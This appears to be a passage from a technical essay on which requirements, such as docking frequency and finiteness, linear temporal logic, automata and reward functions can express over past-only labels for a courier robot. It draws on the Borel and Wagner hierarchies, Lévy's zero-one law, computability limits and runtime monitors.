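The Borel hierarchy classifies sets by how many such operations they need. Its first level consists of the open sets, written $\Sigma^0_1$, and the closed sets, $\Pi^0_1$. At each further level, $\Sigma^0_{n+1}$ consists of the countable unions of $\Pi^0_n$ sets and $\Pi^0_{n+1}$ of the countable intersections of $\Sigma^0_n$ sets. The recurrence class is thus $\Pi^0_2$ and the persistence class $\Sigma^0_2$. The hierarchy is strict, as Finkel recalls, so on each level some $\Pi^0_n$ sets are not $\Sigma^0_n$ and vice versa. Past-only labels can lower the level of a set but never raise it. The label $f$ differs from them in that no finite prefix of a trace determines its value at step 0, so its labeling function is not continuous.

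### Frequency is one level too high

A trace meets Frequency if for every $k$ there is a step after which the share of docked steps so far stays within $1/k$ of one half. Let $p_k$ hold whenever the share so far is within $1/k$ of one half. This label depends only on the past, and $\Diamond\Box p_k$ expresses the requirement for the tolerance $1/k$. An engineer can therefore require in LTL that the share eventually stay within one percent of one half, or within one millionth. Frequency is the infinite conjunction of these formulas, so it is a countable intersection of $\Sigma^0_2$ sets and hence a $\Pi^0_3$ set.

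A cleverer choice of labels could not avoid the infinite conjunction in this description, by a result that Ki and Linton (1994) proved in *Normal numbers and subsets of N with given densities*. For a set $X$ of numbers between 0 and 1, they define $D_X$ as the collection of all sets of natural numbers whose density lies in $X$. If $X$ contains exactly one number, $D_X$ is $\Pi^0_3$-complete, which means that it is $\Pi^0_3$ and that every $\Pi^0_3$ set is the preimage of $D_X$ under some continuous map. According to *Wadge Degrees of Infinitary Rational Relations* (2008), a set is complete for such a class exactly if it belongs to the class and not to its dual. So $D_{\{1/2\}}$ is not a $\Sigma^0_3$ set, since $\Sigma^0_3$ is the dual of $\Pi^0_3$.

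To apply this to the courier, take any set $A$ of natural numbers and let the robot start at the dock and then be docked at step $n \geq 1$ exactly if $n$ is in $A$. The trace meets Frequency exactly if $A$ has density one half, because the first step makes no difference to the limit. The map from $A$ to the trace is continuous, so if Frequency were a $\Sigma^0_3$ set, $D_{\{1/2\}}$ would be one too. But all omega-regular sets are Boolean combinations of $\Sigma^0_2$ sets, and Selivanov notes that these are all both $\Sigma^0_3$ and $\Pi^0_3$. Past-only labels don't raise the level, so no LTL formula and no Büchi automaton over past-only labels expresses Frequency. (This is about exact agreement on every trace, and does not exclude a formula that disagrees with Frequency only with probability zero.)

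To see the difficulty, suppose a Boolean combination of $\Box\Diamond p_1, \dots, \Box\Diamond p_m$ over past-only labels did express Frequency. The combination's truth value depends only on which labels hold infinitely often. Say that the robot keeps to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ after a prefix $u$ if, from then on, the share of docked steps never differs from one half by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $C(u, \varepsilon)$ be the set of labels that can still hold at some later step if the robot keeps to $\varepsilon$. Among the pairs $(u, \varepsilon)$ for which keeping to $\varepsilon$ is possible, choose one that makes $C(u, \varepsilon)$ as small as possible. If the robot continues within this tolerance and later adopts a stricter one, no new labels become possible, and none drop out because the set was already as small as possible.

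From $u$ on, the robot has two options. It can keep its tolerance at $\varepsilon$ forever, letting the share reach $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$ infinitely often and visiting every label in $C(u, \varepsilon)$ infinitely often. Or it can visit each of these labels once, halve its tolerance, and repeat this forever. On both traces, the labels that hold infinitely often are exactly those in $C(u, \varepsilon)$, so the formula has the same truth value. But only the second trace satisfies Frequency.

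The topological argument also applies to stronger formalisms. A pushdown automaton has an unbounded stack in addition to its finite memory, so it can count. Finkel reports that every language of infinite words accepted by a deterministic pushdown automaton is both $\Sigma^0_3$ and $\Pi^0_3$, so these automata cannot express Frequency under past-only labels either. Nondeterministic automata, however, can express it with a single counter, at least if labels may come with a delay. This follows from another result in Finkel's survey, that nondeterministic Büchi automata with one counter reach the same levels of topological complexity as nondeterministic Turing machines with the Büchi condition. Such a Turing machine can recognise Frequency by guessing when each tolerance takes effect.

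LTL can express a requirement that thresholds on discounted returns cannot, and limit-average rewards can express one that LTL cannot. Suppose the reward at each step depends on past-only labels and never exceeds $M$ in absolute value. If two traces coincide up to step $t$, their discounted returns differ by at most $2M\gamma^{t+1}/(1-\gamma)$, so the return is a continuous function of the trace. If the designer accepts a trace when its return is at least some threshold, the accepted traces form a closed set. Every closed set can be expressed this way, with a penalty whenever $p$ fails and a threshold of 0. If the return must strictly exceed the threshold, the expressible sets are the open ones. Finiteness is neither open nor closed, so no threshold on a discounted return expresses it, although LTL does so over $d$ alone. LTL cannot express Frequency, but the limit average can. If the robot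 earns 1 for each docked step, Frequency requires that the limit average exist and equal one half.

### Wadge reducibility and Wagner's hierarchy

What one formula can express under suitable past-only labels is a question in the theory of Wadge reducibility, which is older than its use in specification. A set $R$ is Wadge reducible to a set $V$ if there is a continuous function $g$ with $R = g^{-1}(V)$. If $V$ is the set of label sequences that satisfy a formula $\varphi$ and $g$ is a past-only labeling, then $R = g^{-1}(V)$ means exactly that $\varphi$ expresses $R$ under $g$. Past-only labelings are slightly more restricted than continuous functions in general, because they have to produce one set of labels at each step. Selivanov calls such functions synchronous and notes that set theorists call them Lipschitz functions.

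Past-only labeling can be viewed as a game between a mover and a labeler. In each round, the mover chooses the next step of the trace, and the labeler responds with a set of labels. After infinitely many rounds, the labeler wins if the label sequence satisfies $\varphi$ exactly when the trace meets $R$. A past-only labeling under which $\varphi$ expresses $R$ is a winning strategy for the labeler. In the earlier argument about Finiteness, the robot followed a winning strategy for the mover by staying away from the dock until the label appeared and then docking.

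By a theorem of Martin, one of the two players has a winning strategy if $R$ and the set $V$ that belongs to $\varphi$ are Borel sets. If the labeler has none, the mover's strategy defines a continuous function that turns every label sequence into a trace with the opposite verdict, and this function reduces $V$ to the complement of $R$. So for any two Borel requirements, either the first reduces to the second or the second reduces to the complement of the first. The resulting order has no infinite descending chains, and among any three sets at least one reduces to another, so topological complexity is very nearly a single scale.

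Wagner, working independently of Wadge, found the part of this scale that omega-regular sets occupy. *Well Quasiorders and Hierarchy Theory* (2018) describes his classification as in a sense the finest possible topological one. Its levels have the order type $\omega^\omega$, which means that an infinite sequence of levels is followed by a further level above all of them, and so on through longer and longer arrangements of infinite sequences. The six classes of Manna and Pnueli are a coarse division of Wagner's classification. $\Box d$ and Parity are on the same level because both are closed and not open, although only Parity needs counting.

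If a past-only labeling reduces one omega-regular set to another, so does some finite transducer, an automaton that outputs labels as it reads. Selivanov derives this from the Büchi–Landweber theorem, by which the winner of a game with an omega-regular winning condition needs only finite memory. So when two omega-regular specifications are compared, labels with unlimited memory have no advantage over finite-state labels. Efficient algorithms for deciding Wadge reducibility between omega-regular sets have existed since 1995, according to Podolskii and Selivanov's *Complexity Aspects of the Extension of Wagner's Hierarchy to k-Partitions* (2024).

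### Labels that arrive late

Some labels become available only after the step they refer to. A laboratory result might concern a sample taken three steps earlier. If $p$ at step $t$ depends on the trace up to $t+3$, let $q$ be the past-only label whose value at each step is the value of $p$ three steps before. Then $p$ is equivalent to $\bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc q$, so allowing $p$ as a label adds nothing to what LTL can express with past-only labels.

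Delays may also vary. In Wadge's version of the game, the labeler may pass as often as necessary, provided that the label sequence becomes infinite. Such labelings correspond to continuous functions, and they make single formulas more powerful. The formula $p$, without any operators, expresses only what the first state settles if the labeler has to respond at once, but it can express "the robot is docked at step 7" if the labeler may pass until step 7 before choosing the first set of labels. Continuous maps still preserve the levels of the Borel hierarchy, so the class of requirements that LTL and automata can express stays the same. A label can therefore depend on later steps without making the comparison trivial, as long as finitely many of them always settle its value.

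### Labels that anticipate

Labels that depend on the whole future have a precedent in program verification. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1991) introduced prophecy variables for proving that a detailed program implements a more abstract one. The abstract program sometimes makes a choice earlier than the detailed one, and the proof then needs a variable whose current value predicts what the detailed program will do. At each step there are finitely many possible predictions, and the conditions on the variable guarantee that adding it leaves the visible behaviour unchanged. A label can similarly be a guess that the formula checks, like the quantified label $q$ in Wolper's formula for Parity. If only the formula depends on the guess, LTL with quantified labels still expresses only omega-regular conditions on the other labels. If past-only labels may depend on the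 guess as well, a short formula expresses Frequency. Let $q$ mark some steps of the trace, and let $p$ hold at a step if there are no marks yet or if the share of docked steps so far is within $1/k$ of one half, where $k$ is the number of marks up to that step. Then $\exists q\,(\Box\Diamond q \wedge \Box p)$ is true exactly on the traces that meet Frequency. If the share tends to one half, someone who knows the whole trace can place the $k$-th mark late enough for the share to stay within $1/k$ from then on. Conversely, if there are infinitely many marks and $p$ always holds, the share must tend to one half. No past-only rule can place these marks correctly on every trace, because $\Box\Diamond q \wedge \Box p$ would then express Frequency over past-only labels, which is impossible.

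## Do past-only labels still limit anything when only probabilities count?

LTL over past-only labels cannot express frequency requirements if the formula has to be right on every trace. Reinforcement learning rarely needs this, because a designer usually scores a policy by the probability that its trace is acceptable. If a formula and a requirement disagree with probability zero, the policy gets the same score under both. This almost-sure agreement is much easier to achieve, and for a single known system, past-only labels achieve it for practically every requirement.

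### One label for one system

Fix the environment and the policy. Together they give each finite prefix a probability, and these numbers determine a probability $P$ for every measurable set of traces. All Borel sets are measurable, so the restriction excludes nothing that an engineer is likely to want. Lévy's zero-one law, named after the French mathematician Paul Lévy, is about how the probability of such a set $R$ changes as the trace unfolds:

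$$P(R \mid \xi_{\le t}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \xi \in R \\ 0 & \text{if } \xi \notin R \end{cases} \qquad \text{for almost every trace } \xi.$$

*On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (2015) states the law in this form for a fixed strategy, and describes it as formalizing the intuition that "things need to get (nearly) decided, eventually". Lévy himself stated it for any property that a sequence of random variables may or may not have, in a French passage translated in *Levy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability* (2009).

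Now let a label $p$ mean "given the trace so far, the requirement is more likely than not to be met":

$$p \in L(\xi, t) \iff P(R \mid \xi_{\le t}) > \tfrac12.$$

This label depends only on the past. On almost every trace in $R$ the conditional probability tends to 1, so $p$ holds from some step on. On almost every other trace it tends to 0, so $p$ fails from some step on. The formula $\Diamond\Box p$ therefore agrees with $R$ almost surely, whatever $R$ is. So does $\Box\Diamond p$, because $p$ changes only finitely often. A reward of 1 whenever $p$ holds has a limit average of 1 on almost every trace in $R$ and 0 on almost every other.

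A theorem in *Sub-game optimal strategies in concurrent games with prefix-independent objectives* (2023) comes close to this. It applies to Markov chains with countably many states and to requirements that, like Finiteness and Frequency, do not depend on any finite initial part of the trace. With probability 1, a trace meets such a requirement if and only if the requirement's probability from the current state tends to 1 along the trace. The label $p$ differs only in using a threshold instead of the limit.

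For example, suppose that after its $n$-th docked step the robot returns to the dock with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, and that if it returns, it does so $k$ steps later with probability $2^{-k}$. Let $R$ be Finiteness. A short calculation shows that, from the third docked step on, $p$ holds exactly when the robot has been away for at least as many steps as it has spent at the dock in total. The trace from the previous section, on which the robot docks each time $p$ holds, is still possible, so $\Box\Diamond p$ does not express Finiteness exactly. But after the $n$-th docked step, the probability that the robot returns from such a long absence is less than $2^{-n}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one the robot makes only finitely many such returns.

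Thresholds on discounted returns remain weaker, as the same courier example shows. After any prefix, the courier has a positive probability of docking infinitely often and a positive probability of docking only finitely often. If a rule rejects a trace because its return is below the threshold, it also rejects every continuation of some prefix of that trace, and with positive probability such a continuation meets Finiteness. If the rule rejects nothing, it accepts traces that violate Finiteness. Rules that require the return to be strictly above the threshold fail in the same way, with acceptance and rejection swapped.

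### What the label has to know

The label $p$ gets its power from $P$. Suppose the courier moves between the dock and a corridor, leaving the dock with probability $a$ at each step and returning from the corridor with probability $b$. The fraction of steps it spends at the dock almost surely tends to $b/(a+b)$, so it meets Frequency with probability one if $a = b$ and with probability zero otherwise. The label for Frequency therefore holds at every step if $a = b$ and never holds otherwise. Although the label is formally past-only, its value is fixed by $a$ and $b$, whatever the courier has done so far.

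A label built for one policy can thus be wrong for another. If the designer builds $p$ for a courier with $a = b = 0.3$ and the courier then changes $b$ to $0.2$, its share of docked steps tends to 0.4, but $p$ still holds at every step. If $p$ were used as a reward, the courier would receive the same amount whatever it did.

### One label for countably many policies

A single label can nevertheless serve many policies. Let $P_1, P_2, \dots$ be the distributions over traces that a list of policies produces, and mix them:

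$$P = \sum_{i \ge 1} 2^{-i} P_i.$$

We build $p$ from $P$. The traces on which $\Diamond\Box p$ and $R$ disagree have probability zero under $P$. They also have probability zero under each $P_i$, since $P$ gives every $P_i$ a positive weight.

If nothing in the building is left to chance and the policies are deterministic, each policy produces a single trace, and we can list these traces. At each step, we find the first trace on the list that agrees with what the robot has done so far, and the label holds if that trace meets the requirement. Eventually every earlier trace on the list that differs from the robot's actual one is ruled out, and from then on the label is correct.

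A finite MDP has at most $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic stationary policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, so one past-only label works for all of them. One label also works if the list includes every deterministic finite-memory policy, or every environment on the given states and actions with rational transition probabilities, because these sets are countable.

Mixing uncountably many systems is less successful. Suppose the courier is docked at each step with probability $\theta$, independently of the other steps, and the designer, who does not know $\theta$, treats it as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Frequency requires $\theta = 1/2$, but the uniform distribution gives that value probability zero, so the label never holds. It is therefore right for almost every $\theta$ but wrong at 1/2, the only value where the courier meets the requirement. The choice of a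 distribution is also hard to justify. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, points out that the probability of a formula given a prefix is defined for an unknown Markov chain only if the chain was drawn at random, whereas in applications people design their systems.

### Frequency when nobody knows the docking probability

For this courier a better label does not mention $\theta$ at all. Let $g$ hold at step $t \geq 1$ if the share of docked steps so far is within $t^{-1/4}$ of one half:

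$$\left|\frac{N_t}{t} - \frac12\right| \le t^{-1/4}.$$

The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far such an average strays from its limit. In the version that Leshem (2026) uses in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, the average of the first $t$ observations almost surely stays within

$$\delta_t = (1+\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{2 s_t^2 \log\log t}{t}}$$

of the true mean from some step on, where $s_t^2$ is the sample variance and $\alpha$ is any positive number. (He adds a tiny minimum width for the case in which the data do not vary.) If $\theta = 1/2$, the variance tends to $1/4$, and $\delta_t$ shrinks faster than $t^{-1/4}$. After 10,000 steps it is about 0.01 for small $\alpha$, while $g$ tolerates a deviation of 0.1. So $g$ eventually always holds. If $\theta \neq 1/2$, the share settles at a fixed distance from one half while the tolerance shrinks to zero, so $g$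 eventually never holds. For $\theta = 0.51$ this takes about a hundred million steps.

Hence $\Diamond\Box g$ agrees with Frequency almost surely for each of the uncountably many values of $\theta$. The same label works if the courier's movements form any finite-state Markov chain, because the stretches between successive visits to a state are then independent and the law of the iterated logarithm applies to them.

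Fischer obtains labels of this kind for all LTL formulas. His monitor observes the states of an unknown finite-state Markov chain and runs a deterministic automaton for the formula alongside it. It builds a graph of the combined states and transitions seen so far, finds the part in which the run is circulating, and checks whether the automaton would accept a run that stayed there forever. For Finiteness, the verdict is "true" if the robot is circulating among places that don't include the dock. A finite chain almost surely ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting, so the verdict is eventually correct with probability one. The monitor needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities only to compute a confidence level for its verdict.

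What a monitor can do depends on whether it knows the Markov chain and whether it can see the chain's states. Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues (2020), in *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains*, describe earlier work on monitors that see only a chain's outputs. These monitors should reject violating runs with probability one and accept satisfying runs with positive probability. If the monitor knows the chain, this is possible for every omega-regular property. If it does not, this is impossible even for $\Box\Diamond p$. Esparza and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the monitor see the states, so that it can recognise when the chain returns to a state it has already visited.

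### The topological limit for unknown parameters

Some requirements are harder than Frequency when $\theta$ is unknown. Suppose the courier's share of docked steps must tend to a rational number. This requirement has no practical use, but it shows what past-only labels cannot do. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) calls a test consistent if the probability of a wrong verdict tends to zero as the data grow, whichever hypothesis is true. Under its criterion, two hypotheses about a coin's bias have a consistent test exactly when both are countable unions of closed sets. The rational numbers are such a union and the irrational numbers are not, so no consistent test can tell whether the bias is rational.

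The LTL pattern $\Diamond\Box r$ can still express the requirement. Given a fixed list of the rational numbers, the candidate at each step $t$ is the first one within $\delta_t$ of the current share, and $r$ holds if the candidate is the same as at the previous step. If $\theta$ is rational, the candidate eventually stays the same. If $\theta$ is irrational, every rational on the list eventually drops out, so the candidate keeps changing forever. So $\Diamond\Box r$ agrees with the requirement almost surely for every $\theta$. No formula $\Box\Diamond q$ can do this. If one did, a test could declare $\theta$ rational whenever $q$ last held at a later step than $r$ last failed. The test's verdict would eventually be right for every $\theta$, and Boeken and colleagues rule out such a test.

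Thomas Cover's 1973 test, which Leshem reviews, avoids the impossibility by allowing exceptions. It eventually identifies every rational mean and rejects every irrational mean outside a set of total length zero.

LTL cannot express some other requirements with any past-only labels. Suppose the share must tend to a number whose binary digits are half ones in the long run. The probability of any finite prefix is a continuous function of $\theta$, so if an LTL formula over past-only labels has probability 0 or 1 for each $\theta$, the values of $\theta$ where it has probability 1 form a $\Sigma^0_3$ set. By Ki and Linton's theorem, the numbers with half ones among their binary digits do not form such a set, so no single choice of past-only labels lets LTL express this requirement almost surely for every $\theta$.

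### Policies that can produce any trace

The label $g$ works for Frequency because random fluctuations die out quickly. But a robot that chooses when to dock can make its docking share approach one half arbitrarily slowly. Suppose it docks whenever its share so far is below $1/2 + 1/\ln t$. Its share tends to one half, so it meets Frequency. After a hundred million steps, however, the share is still about 0.554, while $g$ allows a deviation of only 0.01 at that point. From some step on, the label never holds, so $\Diamond\Box g$ gives a score of zero to a policy that always meets the requirement. This policy needs unbounded memory, which Alur and colleagues permit and Subramani and colleagues do not.

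A wider tolerance would accept this robot but fail on an even slower one. If the building has no randomness and the robot can move freely between the dock and the corridor, every route is the certain outcome of some history-dependent policy. A formula that disagrees with the requirement on even one route then gives the wrong score to the policy that follows that route. Agreeing almost surely under every policy is therefore the same as agreeing on every route, so LTL over past-only labels still cannot express Frequency. The robot from the earlier proof, which visits each possible label and then halves its tolerance, is a policy that a learning algorithm could in principle find.

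When the environment itself is random, almost-sure agreement can still be weaker than agreement on every sequence, even if every policy is allowed. If the lift breaks down at random, no policy can give a particular infinite sequence of breakdowns positive probability, so a formula may misclassify that sequence without affecting any policy's score.

### Independence from the dynamics and the policy

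"Past only" therefore needs a companion condition when specifications are scored by probability: the labeling function must not depend on the unknown dynamics or on the policy. Let $K$ be the set of systems under consideration, each a transition function $T$ with a policy $\pi$, and let $P_{T,\pi}$ be the distribution over traces. A formula $\varphi$ expresses $R$ almost surely over $K$ if there is one past-only labeling function $L$ such that

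$$P_{T,\pi}\big(\{\xi : L(\xi) \models \varphi\} \mathbin{\triangle} R\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every } (T, \pi) \in K,$$

where $\triangle$ denotes the set of traces that belong to one of the two sets but not to the other. The order of choice is essential. If the designer may pick $L$ after learning $T$ and $\pi$, Lévy's law supplies a suitable label for every measurable requirement, and comparing LTL with automata is as empty as it was with unrestricted labels.

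The condition fits a learning agent, which starts without knowing $T$ and changes $\pi$ as it learns. Alur and colleagues require much the same of translations between specifications. How much the condition excludes depends on $K$. If $K$ is countable, requiring the labels to be independent has no effect, because the mixture then provides one label for all the systems in $K$. However, that label needs the conditional probability of $R$ under infinitely many systems, and nothing so far guarantees that a program could compute it.

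## What do limits on computation and memory add?

A past-only label that works for every policy on a countable list may depend on probabilities that no program can calculate. The past-only condition restricts which steps a label may depend on, but doesn't limit how hard the label is to evaluate. A past-only labeling function is computable if some program, given any finite prefix of a trace, halts and outputs the labels that hold at the prefix's last step. Finite-state labels are the special case where a finite automaton can do this. Labels that need a counter or a stack are computable but not finite-state.

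### Violations that a program can detect

With past-only labels, the formulas $\Box p$ express exactly the closed sets. If $p$ must be computable, they express only those closed sets for which some program can read the trace step by step and eventually raise an alarm if and only if the trace violates the requirement.

If $\Box p$ expresses the requirement and $p$ is computable, the program can evaluate $p$ at every step and raise the alarm when $p$ first fails. Conversely, given such an alarm program, let $p$ hold at step $t$ if the program has raised no alarm after $t$ steps of computation on the prefix so far. This label is computable, and it fails at some step on exactly the traces that violate the requirement. But the alarm may come long after the violation. The label built earlier for closed sets fails as soon as no continuation can meet the requirement, but that label may not be computable.

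### A signal that depends on the halting problem

We can number all computer programs that take no input 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose the courier robot can signal "go" at any step, and let *Go* be the requirement that it signals at step $n$ only if program $n$ halts. This requirement is artificial but exact, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every $n$ whether program $n$ halts.

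Go is a safety requirement, because a signal at step $n$ violates it permanently if program $n$ runs forever. Go is $\Box$ applied to the past-only label "every signal so far was for a program that halts". No computable label $p$ can express Go this way. If one could, we could find out whether program $n$ halts by running it and, in parallel, evaluating $p$ along the trace on which the robot signals only at step $n$. If program $n$ halts, we eventually see it halt. If it runs forever, the trace violates Go, so we eventually see $p$ fail. This would decide the halting problem, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

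With $\Box\Diamond$ instead of $\Box$, a computable label is enough. Let $h(t)$ be the largest $m \le t$ such that every signal before step $m$ was for a program that halts within $t$ steps of calculation, and let $p$ hold whenever $h(t) > h(t-1)$. If the trace meets Go, every program the robot signals for eventually halts, so $h$ grows without bound and $p$ holds infinitely often. If the robot signals at step $n$ and program $n$ never halts, $h$ never exceeds $n$, so $p$ holds at most $n$ times.

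The pattern $\Diamond\Box p$ again cannot express Go when $p$ is computable. Suppose it could, and call a prefix safe if all signals in it were for programs that halt. Every safe prefix must have a safe continuation on which $p$ fails at some later step. Otherwise, for some safe prefix $u$, we could decide whether any later program $n$ halts by following $u$, signaling only at step $n$, and watching $p$. After $u$, $p$ would fail at some step if program $n$ runs forever and would never fail if program $n$ halts. The robot can therefore keep choosing such continuations forever, which makes $p$ fail infinitely often on a trace that meets Go.

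Go and Parity are both closed and not open, so computability separates requirements that the topological hierarchy treats as equals. With computable labels, there are also safety requirements that LTL cannot express. Let *Strong Go* require that if the robot signals at step $n$, program $n$ halts on all but finitely many inputs, where the programs now take a number as input. With computable labels, whether an LTL formula is true on the trace with a single signal at step $n$ depends on the answers to finitely many questions of the form "does this checkable event happen infinitely often?". By a standard result of computability theory, the answers to finitely many such questions cannot determine, for every $n$, whether program $n$ halts on all but finitely many inputs. So no LTL formula over computable labels expresses Strong Go, even on this countable list of traces, although a single past-only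 label does if it need not be computable.

### Monitors that stop a program

Research on computer security found similar limits on the policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before a violation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that all such policies are safety properties. The monitor must evaluate each execution independently of others. It cannot allow a bad prefix that later steps might correct, because the program might stop first. And if it rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps. A rule against sending messages after reading a file meets these conditions. A guarantee that nobody is denied a resource forever does not, but it becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum waiting time.

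Schneider also points out that some safety properties have no such monitor. He specifies policies with security automata, which may have infinitely many states as long as the condition on each transition is computable. Such an automaton can specify Go. At step $n$ it moves from state $q_n$ to $q_{n+1}$, on the condition "anything" if program $n$ halts and "no signal" if it does not. Each condition is trivial to evaluate, but no program can compute which condition each transition has.

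The remedy is to require that a program can decide whether any given finite execution is acceptable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) credits this condition to Viswanathan. *Foundations for the Run-Time Monitoring of Reactive Systems* (Viswanathan and Kim, 2005) also places computability constraints on monitors.

In the model of Hamlen and colleagues, every policy would meet Schneider's conditions if labels did not have to be computable. A policy there divides programs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the first event of every execution encodes the program's text, which lets the monitor predict the next few steps. A label can therefore depend on the whole program and still be past-only. Without the computability condition, a label could hold exactly when the program in the first event satisfies the policy, and this label would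 meet all of Schneider's conditions. For example, Hamlen and colleagues note that "every program must eventually halt" meets every condition except computability.

With the computability condition, the class consists of exactly the co-recursively enumerable policies, meaning those for which a program can detect every unacceptable program in finite time. The proof uses a delayed alarm like the one above, in which the label at step $t$ indicates whether the detector has rejected the program's text within $t$ steps of calculation.

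Detecting a violation when it happens is enough to express a policy but may be too late to enforce it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to programs it cannot stop. When a program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another. The policy is that no program uses the resource after its announcement. A monitor can easily detect such a use, but by then two programs may have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the time of the announcement whether the program could ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. A test that detects the later use and one that predicts it would accept the same programs, so they define the same policy, but only the second would help the service. Hamlen and colleagues therefore count a policy as enforceable by a monitor only if a mechanism that rewrites programs before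 they run could enforce it too. The policies that $\Box p$ expresses over computable labels are thus only an upper bound on those a monitor can enforce.

### Wolper's proof and the memory of a clock

Most labels that engineers use can be computed by something much simpler than a general program. Parity needs a label with two states, and Wolper's proof that LTL cannot express parity over $d$ alone shows what the extra state adds.

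His test sequence $w_i$ has $i$ steps before the single absence from the dock, so removing its first step gives $w_{i-1}$. His claim that a formula with $n$ "next" operators has the same truth value on every $w_i$ with $i > n$ follows by induction on the structure of formulas.

- The formula $d$ is true on all of these sequences. If the claim holds for two formulas, it clearly holds for their combinations with "and", "or" and "not".
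- $\bigcirc f$ is true on $w_i$ exactly if $f$ is true on $w_{i-1}$. Since $f$ has only $n-1$ "next" operators and $i - 1 > n - 1$, the truth value does not depend on $i$.
- $\Box f$ is true on $w_i$ if $f$ is true on $w_i$ and on everything that remains after removing steps from the front. By assumption, $f$ has the same truth value on $w_i, w_{i-1}, \dots, w_{n+1}$. So $\Box f$ is true on $w_i$ exactly if $f$ is true on $w_{n+1}$ and $\Box f$ is true on $w_n$, and neither condition mentions $i$.
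- $f\,\mathcal U\,g$ is true if $g$ is true now, or if $f$ is true now and $f\,\mathcal U\,g$ is true at the next step. Applying this repeatedly from $w_i$ down to $w_{n+1}$ shows that $f\,\mathcal U\,g$ is true on $w_i$ exactly if $g$ is true on $w_{n+1}$, or $f$ is true on $w_{n+1}$ and $f\,\mathcal U\,g$ is true on $w_n$.

But the truth value of Parity alternates with $i$, so no formula expresses it. The same argument applies to "docked at every $m$-th step" for every $m \ge 2$.

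Wolper's auxiliary label $q$ holds at exactly the even steps. Once $q$ is added, removing the first step of $w_i$ no longer gives $w_{i-1}$, because the shortened word starts with $q$ false, so the induction fails. Wolper's formula introduces $q$ with a quantifier, but only one labeling satisfies the conditions on $q$. No guessing is therefore needed, and a two-state automaton can supply $q$ as a past-only label.

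Wolper preferred to put the memory into the operators of the logic. His extended temporal logic has an operator for every right-linear grammar, which produces words from left to right using only finite memory. The grammar with the rules $V_0 \to v_1 V_1$ and $V_1 \to v_2 V_0$ produces only the infinite word $v_1 v_2 v_1 v_2 \dots$, so its operator, applied to $d$ and "true", expresses Parity. Satisfiability for this logic is no harder than for LTL, where it is PSPACE-complete. For LTL with quantified labels, satisfiability is nonelementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

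A two-state clock is not enough for every task of this kind. If each label comes from an automaton with at most $k$ states, and $m$ is a prime greater than $k$, then LTL cannot express "docked at every step divisible by $m$", however many such labels it uses. While the robot stays docked, each automaton eventually repeats a cycle of at most $k$ states, so all the labels repeat with a common period $C$, the least common multiple of $1, \dots, k$. If one robot is away from the dock only at step $i$ and another only at step $i + C$, then for large $i$ their label sequences differ only in that the second contains one more copy of a block of length $C$. An induction like Wolper's, with blocks instead of single steps, shows that a given formula has the same truth value on both sequences when $i is large enough. But $m$ does not divide $C$, so if $i$ is divisible by $m$, then $i + C$ is not, and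 only the first robot violates the requirement.

With any fixed limit on the number of states per label, automata can express more than LTL. The difference disappears only if labels may have any finite number of states.

### Automaton states as labels

As before, the difference disappears because labels can track the state of a deterministic automaton. With a parity automaton, we can write out the resulting LTL formula. (The name has nothing to do with the courier's Parity requirement.) A parity automaton gives each of its states a number, its priority, and accepts a sequence if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Deterministic parity automata recognise all omega-regular properties. Let the label $r_c$ hold whenever the automaton is in a state with priority $c$. The automaton accepts exactly if

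$$\bigvee_{e \text{ even}} \Big( \Box\Diamond r_e \wedge \bigwedge_{c > e} \Diamond\Box \neg r_c \Big).$$

For Finiteness, docked steps have priority 1 and all others priority 0. The formula then reduces to $\Box\Diamond r_0 \wedge \Diamond\Box\neg r_1$, which means that the robot eventually stops docking.

The construction only requires that whenever the label class contains a labeling function, it also contains the function that tracks the state of any deterministic automaton reading those labels. LTL and automata are equally expressive over any such class. Finite-state, computable and past-only labels all meet this requirement. So do labels computed by a machine with one counter or one stack, because the machine can run the automaton in its own finite memory. Memoryless labels and labels with at most $k$ states don't meet it.

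The same step turns a reward machine into a Markov reward without enlarging the environment's state. If a label $r_u$ holds whenever the machine is in state $u$, then a reward function of the current transition and labels can give the same reward as the machine. For the courier's Parity, this function gives a penalty whenever the label for "even" holds and the robot is not docked. So reward machines and Markov rewards can express the same objectives over finite-state labels.

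Reward machines remain different from LTL because they combine what happens at different steps in a different way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL on the grounds that they cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. This is too strong in general, since a reward machine with a threshold on its discounted return can express Parity, which concerns infinitely many steps. The claim does hold for Finiteness, which no such threshold can express over any past-only labels, with or without limits on memory.

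### Counters and stacks

Suppose the courier's customers can send parcels back, and the robot must never have made more returns than pickups. With labels for "pickup" and "return", no finite automaton recognises this requirement. If one with $k$ states did, it would accept a trace with $k$ pickups, then $k$ returns, then no more of either. During the pickups, it would visit some state twice. Cutting out the pickups between the two visits would give a trace that the automaton also accepts, but that has more returns than pickups. Adding finite-state labels doesn't make the requirement recognisable by a finite automaton.

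Suppose a label $m$ can use a counter that goes up with each pickup and down with each return, and $m$ holds from the moment the counter would fall below zero. Then $\Box\neg m$ expresses the requirement, and so does a reward with a penalty whenever $m$ holds.

Counters can also track shares. If a counter goes up by 51 at each step away from the dock and down by 49 at each docked step, it is at or above zero exactly when the share of docked steps so far is at most 51 percent. LTL can then require that the share eventually stay within this limit. LTL still cannot express frequency itself with these labels, or with any others that depend only on the past.

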